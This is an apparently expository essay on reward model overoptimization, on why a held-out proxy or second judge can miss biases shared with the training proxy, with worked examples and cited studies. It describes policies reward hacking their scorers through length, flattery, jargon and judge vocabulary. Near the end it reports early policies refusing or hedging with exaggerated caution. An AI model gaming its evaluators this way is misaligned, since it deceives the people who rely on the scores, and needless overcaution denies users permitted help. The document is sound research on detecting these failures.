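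A judge's bias can grow even if the judge never changes. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 points for every 100 words, regardless of content. When the policy's answers average 200 words, the judge overrates them by an average of 0.2 points. After optimization has lengthened them to an average of 800 words, it overrates them by 0.8. The bias is constant only if the average error is the same at every checkpoint, and using the same judge does not guarantee that.

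Even a growing bias is sometimes harmless. If a proxy's score is always double the true quality, the bias grows as the policy improves and shrinks as it gets worse, so the proxy and the true quality still peak together. Early stopping fails when the bias keeps growing after true quality starts to fall, and grows fast enough that the proxy's score still rises.

A constant bias still matters for other decisions. If the judge always adds a point, an engineer who releases a policy once it scores 8 out of 10 will release one whose true score is 7.

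### What a gap between two proxies shows

An engineer who can't measure the hidden error might still stop optimizing when the visible gap begins to widen. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Anthropic, 2022) trained reward models on two halves of a set of preferences and used a growing gap between their scores as evidence that the policy was exploiting one of them. It calls such experiments "not conclusive" because both reward models may fail in correlated ways.

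A widening gap is good reason to investigate, but it doesn't locate the turnover. Suppose an engineer observes $P = 10t$ and $H = 10t - 0.5t^2$, so the visible gap is $0.5t^2$. These scores fit each of the following cases:

| Share of the error repeated | True quality | Turnover | Quality at turnover | Quality at $t = 10$, where $H$ peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10t - 0.5t^2$ | $t = 10$ | 50 | 50 |
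| 0.5 | $10t - t^2$ | $t = 5$ | 25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | $10t - 2.5t^2$ | $t = 2$ | 10 | −150 |

The engineer sees the same two curves in all three cases, so any stopping rule that uses only these curves stops at the same point in all three and can be right in at most one. More sophisticated analysis of the scores can't help, because the scores are the same in all three cases.

*Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (2026) proves a similar result for people who rate notes. In its model, each reviewer has an ideology, and each note has a quality and a political leaning. For any method that estimates quality from the ratings alone, there are two sets of these values that produce identical ratings but disagree about which of two notes is better. The method must give the same answer for both sets, so it is wrong for at least one of them.

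Ratings cannot distinguish a note's quality from a leaning that all the reviewers share. Suppose a rating equals the note's quality plus the reviewer's ideology times the note's leaning. A note with leaning 1 is rated 3 if its quality is 3 and the reviewer is neutral, with ideology 0, but also if its quality is 1 and the reviewer's ideology is 2. So if every reviewer's ideology is two points higher than assumed, the note's quality can be two points lower with no change in any rating. A neutral note of quality 2, which seemed worse than this note, would then be better.

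*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for language models that judge other language models. Without correct labels, the judges' scores generally don't determine the true ranking unless one makes assumptions about how the judges behave. One such assumption is that a judge makes each kind of mistake at the same rate for every model it scores. For the checkpoints of a single run, the judge would then be as accurate on the last checkpoint as on the first, which there is specific reason to doubt if the run was optimized against a similar judge.

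The gap can also widen without any decline in quality. If $P = 10t$ and both $H$ and $V$ are $8t$, the gap grows while the policy continues to improve, as can happen when the training proxy's errors are random noise. Wahi describes a production system in which a prompt change that copied a judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

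A small gap also does not prove that the policy is safe to optimize further. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies to answer medical questions. A language model scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Three stronger models from different companies then scored the answers with the same rubric. When the model used in training was accurate, its scores closely tracked those of the three stronger models throughout the run.

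Mahmoud and colleagues then compared the trained policy with the starting one. The three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the starting policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. The training score and the held-out score both used the rubric, so its omissions caused almost no gap between them. The judgements without the rubric also came from language models and may contain errors too, but they show how two proxies can agree closely and both miss a decline in quality.

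Some methods are designed in a way that reduces the gap between two scorers' ratings. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (2023) trains two scorers on separate sets of 10,000 comparisons, uses one to pick the best of up to 256 answers, and measures how much lower the other rates that answer. This gap was much larger for ordinary reward models than for the paper's own method, in which a language model rates an answer on a fixed set of features and training fits only 14 coefficients to combine those ratings. With so few coefficients, each scorer has little opportunity to learn errors that the other doesn't share. But if the language model rates answers too highly on a feature, both scorers use those inflated ratings, and the gap won't reveal the error.

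### Estimating the hidden error

An engineer who knows about a particular bias can try to subtract it, for example by estimating how much a judge's scores rise with answer length and removing that part. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) analyses a correction of this kind and finds that it depends on the assumption that true quality is unrelated to length. If longer answers really are better on some prompts, the correction removes real quality along with the bias. No one can tell from the scores whether the assumption holds, so the paper checks whether the correction improves agreement with a small set of trusted labels.

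Scoring the same content written at two lengths also provides new information, because the quality of the content is the same and any difference in score comes from the length. This test works only for a bias someone has already thought of.

Measuring true quality at a single checkpoint would also help. In the worked example with $s = 0.5$, suppose experts grade the answers at $t = 5$ and find a true quality of 25. The training proxy is 50 and the held-out proxy is 37.5, so they overstate quality by 25 and 12.5 points, and the held-out proxy shares half of the training proxy's error. The engineer could then estimate true quality at later checkpoints from the proxies alone, by subtracting twice the gap between them from the training score. At $t = 8$, the proxies are 80 and 48, which gives $80 - 2 \times 32 = 16$, the correct value.

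The estimate is correct only if the share stays at one half. If the share had risen to 0.7 by $t = 8$, the held-out proxy would be 60.8 instead of 48, and the same calculation would give a quality of 41.6. The engineer would conclude that quality had risen from 25, when it had fallen to 16.

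## Where shared bias comes from and why optimization enlarges it

Two scorers usually share a bias because raters with similar tastes supplied their labels, they started from similar pretrained language models, or they apply the same written criteria.

### Labels

A reward model learns from raters' choices between pairs of answers, so it can learn to reward anything that predicts those choices, including length, flattery and a confident tone. A second reward model trained on other choices by the same raters can learn to reward the same features.

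In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured how much scorers rely on five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote an answer to each of 100 questions to contain more of it, for instance by padding a concise answer with redundant phrases. Rewriting can change other things too, so the model then rewrote the new version to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Three people judged each pair, and their majority view was the standard.

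Four reward models, all trained on the same public collection of preferences, disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tested as judges, chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

Some of these preferences were already visible in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two answers used list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The reward models relied on the features far more than people did. On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

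The study used the raters' majority view as the standard, so it can't detect errors that raters and models share. The reward models' preferences on list formatting differed from people's on only about 15% of pairs, since people liked lists too. If lists don't make answers more useful, the people and the models made the same error.

Faulty labels can also mislead an optimizer when correctness isn't a matter of taste. Wahi mentions an incident in which corrupted labels led to the removal of correct compliance rules from a prompt. On held-out examples with the same corruption, the prompt would have scored better without those rules.

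### The pretrained model

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text and training it further on preference comparisons. Some of the original model's leanings survive this training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading public reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every entry in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work with this method, a Gemma-based model scored variations of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

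Across 27 positively worded questions, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. With negative wording, such as "the worst thing ever", the pattern reversed. The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on the two families with identical data and settings, the difference persisted.

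Neither "love" nor "freedom" is a wrong answer, so the experiment shows where preferences come from without showing that they are errors. Still, a second reward model built on the same pretrained model can keep a leaning that didn't come from preference data, even when it is trained on new comparisons. Using a different pretrained model would help with leanings specific to one family, but not with those that both families learned from similar text. Comparing Llama with Gemma can't reveal those shared leanings either.

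### The written specification

Rubrics, test suites and judges' instructions can leave out a requirement or describe it in a way that lets poor work qualify. If a test suite checks a program's output but not its memory use, for example, every grader that runs those tests will pass a program that uses far too much memory, even if the graders come from different companies and were trained on different data. In the medical experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, this kind of omission kept the scores of several different models close together while the answers got worse overall.

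A criterion can also be too easy to satisfy with the right words. In the production system that Wahi describes, copying the judge's vocabulary more than tripled the pass rate on a criterion called rationale alignment. A second judge with the same criterion would have caught this only if those words had less effect on its verdicts.

### Errors that carry over between models

An input optimized to fool one neural network can also fool another. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained networks on each. They then created adversarial examples by altering test images just enough to make one network misclassify all of them. Networks trained on the other half misclassified 5–8% of these images, compared with 2–3% of images with a similar amount of random noise.

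When the researchers enlarged the alterations, networks trained on the other half of the data misclassified 22–50% of the images, while random noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3%. Networks with a different shape, trained on the same half as the original network, misclassified 96–98%. Separate training data removed much of the shared error but left a substantial part. The amount of shared error can vary greatly. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) found in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that different models tend to draw similar boundaries between classes, but they also constructed cases in which adversarial examples don't transfer at all.

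Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Among 349 models on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

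Shared mistakes also distort grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grading model had given the same one.

Two models may agree on a wrong answer just because that answer is tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, a 2026 paper, therefore uses how often other models' wrong answers coincide on the same question to estimate how much agreement to expect. This estimate matters for explaining the agreement, but less for early stopping, because a shared error does the same harm whatever its cause.

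*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even stronger overlap. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the votes didn't show which model was right.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. By the formula for correlated judges, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes everyone wrong in the same direction. But human forecasters face surprises too, and the paper gives their typical range as 0.1 to 0.3.

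### How optimization concentrates the bias

The language model measurements use fixed questions. In proxy optimization, the proxy scores answers that the policy writes, so the distribution of answers shifts during training. It shifts toward high scores, and among equally good answers, the ones the proxy overrates score highest. Two of the conditions for early stopping therefore fail, because the distribution changes and the answers developers used to train and test the proxy are no longer representative.

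A standard formula for reinforcement learning shows how this works. Suppose training maximizes the proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. For a given prompt, the ideal result gives each answer $y$ the probability

$$\pi_\beta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the proxy score, and $\beta$ grows as the penalty weakens. If the proxy overrates an answer by $b$ points, the answer becomes $e^{\beta b}$ times as common relative to an equally good answer that the proxy scores correctly.

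Suppose 1% of the starting policy's answers are flattering, the proxy overrates flattery by 2 points, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Flattery then appears in 7% of answers at $\beta = 1$, 36% at $\beta = 2$ and 80% at $\beta = 3$. The average overrating grows from 0.02 points under the starting policy to 1.6 at $\beta = 3$. Wahi argues more generally that the proxy's error can grow even if the policy doesn't move into unfamiliar territory, because optimization can concentrate on an error near the starting point.

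The formula also shows when quality falls. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the answer, such as its quality or its length, differentiating the average of $f$ gives

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}[f] = \mathrm{Cov}(f, r),$$

where the covariance is over the answers that the policy gives at that value of $\beta$. Setting $f = r$ makes the right-hand side the variance of the proxy score, which is never negative, so the average proxy score can't fall. Setting $f$ to true quality shows that quality rises only while better answers tend to get higher proxy scores. The turnover comes when this covariance reaches zero and becomes negative, which means that the policy's higher-scoring answers have become the worse ones. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive a matching condition for a softened form of best-of-n sampling.

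By the same rule, a held-out proxy's average score keeps rising as long as its scores on the current answers correlate positively with the training proxy's scores, even if both proxies score those answers incorrectly.

### Beyond the range of the training data

Optimization can also produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Suppose longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to score them higher. Optimization then lengthens the answers past the point where extra length helps, but their scores keep rising. This is an example of extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues had also seen it in practice, when optimized policies wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

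To put invented numbers on the example, let $L$ be the length of an answer in hundreds of words and its true quality be $8L - L^2$, which peaks at 400 words. The training comparisons contain only answers of 100 to 300 words. The reward model learns the straight line $3 + 4L$, which is close to the true quality over that range.

| Length of answers | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 7 | 7 |
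| 200 words | 12 | 11 |
| 300 words | 15 | 15 |
| 400 words | 16 | 19 |
| 600 words | 12 | 27 |
| 800 words | 0 | 35 |

The reward model correctly picks the better of any two answers of different lengths between 100 and 300 words, but it always picks the worse one between 400 and 800 words. A second reward model trained on different comparisons from the 100-to-300-word range could easily learn the same line relating score to length, because neither data set includes longer answers. Both scores would then keep rising as the answers grew from 400 to 800 words and their quality fell from 16 to 0.

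The shared bias in this example comes entirely from the limited range of the data, not from anyone mistakenly preferring long answers. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward model both supplied the labels and scored the results, so the labels were flawless, but the score still declined.

### Why the reward model's own validation accuracy is not enough

Developers validate a reward model on comparisons held out from its training. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of their 100,000 comparisons for this. But these comparisons contain answers from before the optimization, so they measure the reward model's accuracy on the old distribution. In the length example, validation accuracy would be 100%.

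A proxy that is wrong about only a few answers can still fail badly under optimization. Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and built a proxy that matched the true score except among its own top-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. If this reversal affects the top 5%, a random answer has a 5% chance of falling in the faulty region, but the highest-scoring of 50 answers falls there with probability $1 - 0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. With more than roughly 50 candidates, selecting less aggressively gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-scoring answer.

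The networks tested by Szegedy and colleagues are an extreme case. They misclassified only about 2% of ordinary test images but all of the images that the researchers had optimized against them. One explanation the paper suggests is that such images are so improbable that a test set almost never contains one, but they lie close to nearly every ordinary image, so optimization can find them.

Reward models with similar benchmark results can also differ in bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models further on pairs in which the version with more jargon, flattery or another unwanted feature was labelled as worse. This halved the average gap between how often models and people chose that version, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The models' overall scores on RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, stayed about the same.

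Validation loss can still help in choosing a reward model. Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. They compared validation loss with the score reached by selecting the best of 1,000 answers, and found what they call weak evidence for this. All the reward models had the same type of architecture and were trained on labels from the same gold model, so the result may not extend to reward models with different biases. An engineer also can't use this result to decide how far to optimize against the chosen model.

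Collecting new comparisons from the current policy and retraining the reward model brings its training data closer to what the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning, in which the gold score at distance $d$ from the starting policy is $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$. (Here $\beta$ is a fitted constant, not the strength of optimization.) If engineers divide the distance into $k$ equal stages and retrain before each one, the gains add up to

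$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\left(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\right).$$

Setting the slope to zero puts the turnover at $k$ times its original distance. This calculation assumes that distances add up across stages and that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail once the stages become too short. Retraining does not remove the raters' own biases.

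### When quality does not turn over

True quality does not always rise and then fall as an imperfect proxy is optimized. For best-of-n sampling, the result depends on how true quality varies with the proxy's ranking of the starting policy's answers. Let $u$ be an answer's rank, from 0 for the lowest proxy score to 1 for the highest. The rank of the answer selected from $n$ candidates has the density $nu^{n-1}$, which concentrates near 1 as $n$ grows. Selection mostly avoids low-ranked answers when $n$ is small, but chooses among the highest-ranked ones when $n$ is large, so whether further optimization helps then depends on how true quality varies with rank among those top answers.

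Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes according to the slope of true quality at the two ends of the ranking:

| True quality at the lowest ranks | True quality at the highest ranks | Effect of more optimization |
|---|---|---|
| Rises with rank | Rises with rank | Steady improvement |
| Rises with rank | Falls with rank | Improvement, then decline |
| Falls with rank | Rises with rank | Decline, then improvement |
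| Falls with rank | Falls with rank | Decline from the start |

Quality therefore need not start to decline if better answers keep getting higher proxy ranks, even among the highest-ranked answers. If quality declines and then improves, an engineer who stops at the first sign of decline misses the later improvement.

Khalaf and colleagues state that the curve can change direction at most once for any bounded true reward, but this is too general. If true quality is $u - u^{10} + 0.5u^{100}$, for example, its average under best-of-n sampling is

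$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{n}{n+10} + \frac{0.5\,n}{n+100}.$$

This rises from 0.41 at $n = 1$ to 0.53 at $n = 3$, falls to 0.31 at around $n = 50$, and then climbs back toward 0.5. The claim does hold if true quality has at most one peak or trough as the proxy rank increases. Even then, the peak or trough can lie at so low a rank that the curve would have turned before $n = 1$. Best-of-n sampling then shows only the part after the turn, such as a decline with no improvement before it.

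The proxy scores alone can't show which shape applies. For every proxy, the ranks $u$ are by construction spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average rank of the selected answer is $n/(n+1)$. The four cases differ only in the true quality of the answers at each rank.

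## What a held-out proxy does detect

A held-out proxy detects errors in the training proxy that the two don't share. Some of these errors are chance variation in individual scores. The rest are quirks that a reward model learned from its particular training data, and a policy can exploit them just as it exploits a shared bias.

### Luck in the scores

When an engineer picks the answers with the highest training scores, a second score shows how much of their lead came from errors specific to the training score. Suppose an answer's training score is $X + U + Z_1$ and its second score is $X + U + Z_2$, where $X$ is the true value, $U$ is an error common to both scores, and $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are errors specific to each. All four variables are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1.

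Among answers with a training score of 3, $X$, $U$ and $Z_1$ each average 1, because they have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. The second score averages 2, because it contains $X$ and $U$ but not $Z_1$, and its own error $Z_2$ averages 0. The true value averages only 1.

The score drops from 3 in training to 2 on the held-out proxy, so a third of the training score was luck. The held-out proxy does not detect the remaining error, which is the difference between 2 and the true score of 1.

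In best-of-n sampling, the three averages keep the same proportions however many candidates there are:

| Candidates, $n$ | Training score | Second score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 4.34 | 2.90 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 5.61 | 3.74 | 1.87 |

The gap between the two scores widens from 0 to 1.87, but the true value never falls. An engineer who stopped as soon as the gap opened would give up most of the improvement. It would be better to reduce the luck. If the engineer could average many training scores with independent values of $Z_1$, the best of 100 candidates would have a true value of 1.77 instead of 1.45.

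### Using one set of scores to choose and to evaluate

An engineer who uses a language model judge may already have several scores for each candidate answer. If all of them are used both to choose the best answer and to report its quality, the reported quality includes the luck that helped that answer win. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) separates the two uses. If the judge has scored every candidate $K$ times, the method chooses the candidate with the highest average over $J$ of these scores and evaluates it with the other $K - J$. It then repeats this with the scores in other roles and averages the results. With $K = 3$ and $J = 2$, it chooses with scores 1 and 2 and evaluates with score 3, then chooses with 2 and 3 and evaluates with 1, then chooses with 3 and 1 and evaluates with 2.

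The method estimates the judge's mean for the chosen answer, which is the average score the judge would give if it scored that answer infinitely many times. Shah and Li assume that all scores are independent and that the judge's scores for a given answer come from the same distribution. They prove that, under these assumptions, an unbiased estimate (one that is correct on average) can be made from the existing scores if and only if $J < K$.

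It is easy to see why $J < K$ is enough, since the scores that evaluate the winner had no part in choosing it. To see why it is necessary, suppose there are two candidates and the judge only passes or fails them. The first passes with probability $\mu$ and the second always fails. If the first passes at least once in $J$ scores, it wins, and otherwise the two are tied and it wins half the time. The average judge's mean of the winner is therefore

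$$\mu\left[1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\mu)^J\right],$$

a polynomial of degree $J + 1$ in $\mu$. Any quantity computed from $K$ scores per candidate has an average of degree at most $K$, because each score of the first candidate contributes one factor of $\mu$ or $1 - \mu$. The two can be equal for every $\mu$ only if $J + 1 \le K$. An engineer who wants to choose with all $K$ scores can get around this limit by asking the judge for one fresh score of the winner.

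In one of Shah and Li's simulations, the judge's mean scores for eight candidates were between 0.2 and 0.8, and single scores varied around those means with a standard deviation of 0.6. The selection used one score per candidate. Estimates that reused the selection scores had a typical error of about 0.85 with four scores per candidate and 0.83 with eight. When selection and evaluation used separate scores, the typical error was 0.24 with four and 0.14 with eight. If the estimate must be exactly unbiased and each split leaves only one score for evaluation, the worst-case squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, whereas a slightly biased estimate can achieve $1/K$.

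Shah and Li say that the judge's mean can differ from human preference. In the example with normal distributions, the method would correctly give a judge's mean of 2 for an answer whose true value is 1.

Shah and Li also give a formula for scores that are correlated. They write score $k$ of candidate $m$ as

$$R_{m,k} = \mu_m + \sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,U_m + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,Z_{m,k}\right),$$

where $U_m$ is an error that all scores of the candidate share, $Z_{m,k}$ is fresh noise, $\sigma$ is the overall size of the error, and $\rho$ is the correlation. If a candidate's selection scores average $a$, its held-out scores will on average overstate $\mu_m$ by

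$$\frac{J\rho}{1 + (J-1)\rho}\,(a - \mu_m).$$

When the scores are independent, $\rho = 0$ and the overstatement is zero. The example with normal distributions fits this formula if $\mu_m$ is the true value, $\rho = 1/2$ and $J = 1$. The fraction is then one half. The training score of 3 overstates the true value of 1 by 2 points, and the second score overstates it by 1 point.

Averaging more scores before choosing raises the fraction. With $\rho = 1/2$ and $J = 7$, it is 7/8, because averaging removes most of the luck but not the shared error. The selection and held-out scores then nearly agree, even though both are too high.

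In simulations with candidates' means between 0 and 1, the method overstated its target by 0.04 at a correlation of 0.1, by 0.14 at 0.4, and by 0.24 at 0.8. Shah and Li used only synthetic scores, so it is still unknown how independent a real judge's repeated scores are.

### When noise can cause a decline

This kind of luck is regressional Goodhart, so it exaggerates progress but doesn't usually reverse it. Gao and colleagues show this for cases where quality is normally distributed and the noise is independent of quality and either normally distributed or small.

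"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also estimates the size of regressional Goodhart from its fitted curves. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with the distance $d$ from the starting policy, and the term $\alpha d$ in the paper's formulas is the linear part of the gold score. The paper interprets the difference between the two slopes as regressional Goodhart. In its calculation, retraining the reward model during the run delays the point where the gold score starts to fall, but leaves $\alpha$, and therefore the difference between the slopes, unchanged.

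For the ideal reinforcement learning policy, the result doesn't depend on normal distributions. Its average quality rises as long as quality and proxy score have a positive covariance among its answers. If the proxy score is $X + Z$, optimization of strength $\beta$ multiplies the probability of an answer by a factor proportional to

$$e^{\beta(X+Z)} = e^{\beta X}\,e^{\beta Z}.$$

Because the factor splits into a part for $X$ and a part for $Z$, $X$ and $Z$ remain independent if they were independent at the start. Their covariance is then zero, so the covariance of $X$ with $X + Z$ is the variance of $X$, which is positive. Likewise, a shared error that is independent of quality, such as $U$ in the example, inflates both scores but doesn't cause a turnover.

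This argument requires the average of $e^{\beta Z}$ to be finite. It is infinite for a heavy-tailed error, one whose large values become rare more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that such errors can undo optimization completely. Suppose that the error $Z$ is heavy-tailed and independent of the true value $X$, and that very large values are sufficiently rarer for $X$ than for $Z$. Under mild technical conditions,

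$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z \ge t] \to \mathbb{E}[X] \quad \text{as } t \to \infty.$$

Answers selected for extremely high scores are then no better on average than answers picked at random. Such a score most likely comes from one enormous error, which is enough by itself whatever the answer's quality. If the error's tail is instead thinner than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected answers grows without bound as the required score rises.

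A simple example shows why a second proxy helps. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and a scorer measures it exactly, except that it adds 100 points to one answer in 1,000 at random. The highest-scoring of 10 candidates has an average quality of 1.52, and the highest-scoring of 100 has 2.27. With 1,000 candidates, at least one usually gets the bonus, and a candidate with the bonus wins regardless of its quality, so the average falls to 1.37. With 3,000, it falls to 0.89.

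If a second scorer makes the same kind of mistake on other answers, its average for the chosen answers is their true quality plus a constant 0.1. This average peaks at the same number of candidates as the true quality, so an engineer could use it for early stopping. With even more candidates, quality would partly recover, because several candidates would have the bonus and the best of those would be chosen. A heavy-tailed error prevents this recovery because there is always a rarer, larger error to find.

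Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy. Suppose one in a billion of the starting policy's answers scores above 1,000. A policy that gives such an answer once in 1,000 replies raises its average score by at least 1. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.013, compared with 0.19 for picking the better of two answers. Training won't necessarily find such a policy.

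To find out whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two public ones, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller model. Starling's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normal. On 30,000 random strings of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, the smaller model's scores were also roughly normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the best string they found in 1% of its answers would gain only about 0.02 points, and its divergence from the starting policy would be more than 13, greater than that from choosing the best of 60,000 answers. They couldn't search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, so rarer extremes may exist.

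If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimization shouldn't lower quality, yet Gao and colleagues measured a decline. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because the features that earn undeserved points also make answers worse. They also acknowledge that the reward models used by Gao and colleagues may have had heavy-tailed errors.

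Errors can depend on quality even if they average zero at every level of quality. In an example from the same paper, quality is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy scores answers exactly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, and adds a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 to the rest. Answers that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are ordinary answers with large positive errors. A second score with its own independent errors would equal the true quality on average, so it would reveal this decline.

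The average quality in this example approaches 1 as the required score increases, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better ordinary answers need slightly less luck to reach a high score. Their main point still holds, because the average would grow without limit if the errors were independent of quality.

### Two reward models from one set of preferences

A reward model's errors usually depend on the content of the answer rather than on chance, so detecting the errors specific to that model requires a second model trained on different comparisons.

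*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a split-data experiment that used such a model. Anthropic's researchers thought it would be more rigorous to have the online crowdworkers who had supplied the preferences also compare versions of the policy saved during training. But that was slow and expensive, so they adapted the supervised method of splitting data. They trained a "train" model on half of the comparisons and a "test" model on the other half, then optimized the policies against the "train" model.

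The policies and reward models came in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, all seven policies trained against the largest train model. In another, each policy trained against a train model of its own size. Test models of all seven sizes scored every policy throughout its training, which gave 49 combinations of policy and test model in each set. To put the scores on a common scale, the researchers subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand separate samples.

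In every case, the train and test scores agreed closely at first but later diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. In his book chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert puts the point where gains stopped carrying over at about 150,000 training samples. After that, part of each gain on the train model came from quirks that model had learned from its half of the data.

Larger reward models were more robust. After 200,000 samples, larger test models distinguished more clearly between policies of different sizes. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored badly on the largest test model. That model is also a proxy, so this is evidence that small reward models have more idiosyncratic error, but not that large ones have little shared bias.

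The paper warns that the train and test models may have "correlated robustness failures". This fits poorly with its explanation of the divergence, which is that the test model doesn't suffer from over-optimization because neither the policy nor the train model had seen its half of the data. The warning is the better guide. Both halves came from the same data collection, with the same instructions to crowdworkers and answers written mostly by the same 52-billion-parameter models, and the researchers trained both reward models in the same way. The halves therefore differed mainly by chance differences in sampling, and this comparison can detect only the errors that come from those differences.

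The researchers did run the crowdworker comparison on another group of policies, for which they had collected fresh comparisons and retrained the reward model roughly every week. Crowdworkers talked with two versions of a policy at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being preferred. One point of reward model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points.

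The crowdworkers' ratings of the policies improved substantially during training, but much less than the reward model's scores on held-out prompts had predicted. A good part of the discrepancy came from the prompts. On a held-out prompt, the policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation where other models had written the earlier ones, whereas the versions the crowdworkers compared wrote every reply. When the researchers used the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions were considerably closer to the ratings. So the held-out prompts did not represent how people used the policy, which is an ordinary validation problem that better prompts would fix.

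Another possible source of error was adding up score differences. If A scores 2 points higher than B, and B scores 2 points higher than C, the reward model predicts that people prefer A to B and B to C 88% of the time each, and A to C 98% of the time. Even if the first two predictions are right, the third may be too high. The researchers therefore recalculated the ratings from the reward model's choices between pairs of replies instead of its scores, but this made little difference. The remaining discrepancy is mostly real disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers.

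This comparison can't show whether the warning in the split-data experiment came at the right time, because the two used different policies. It also can't reveal mistakes that the crowdworkers make consistently, since they supplied both the training preferences and the final ratings.

A second reward model is also least reliable late in a run. As answers improve, the differences between them become harder to judge. The final reward model picked the answer crowdworkers preferred 74% of the time on comparisons from the earliest policies. Its accuracy was 70% on answers that an earlier reward model had selected as the best of several, and 67% on answers from the optimized policies.

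The same project shows that an engineer can get some warning from held-out prompts even without a second reward model. Early on, many policies answered any slightly sensitive question with exaggerated caution, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. On held-out prompts, such a policy's average harmlessness score was near the top of the range the reward model gave its own comparison data, while its average helpfulness score was well inside the corresponding range. The researchers concluded that they had optimized harmlessness too far and helpfulness too little.

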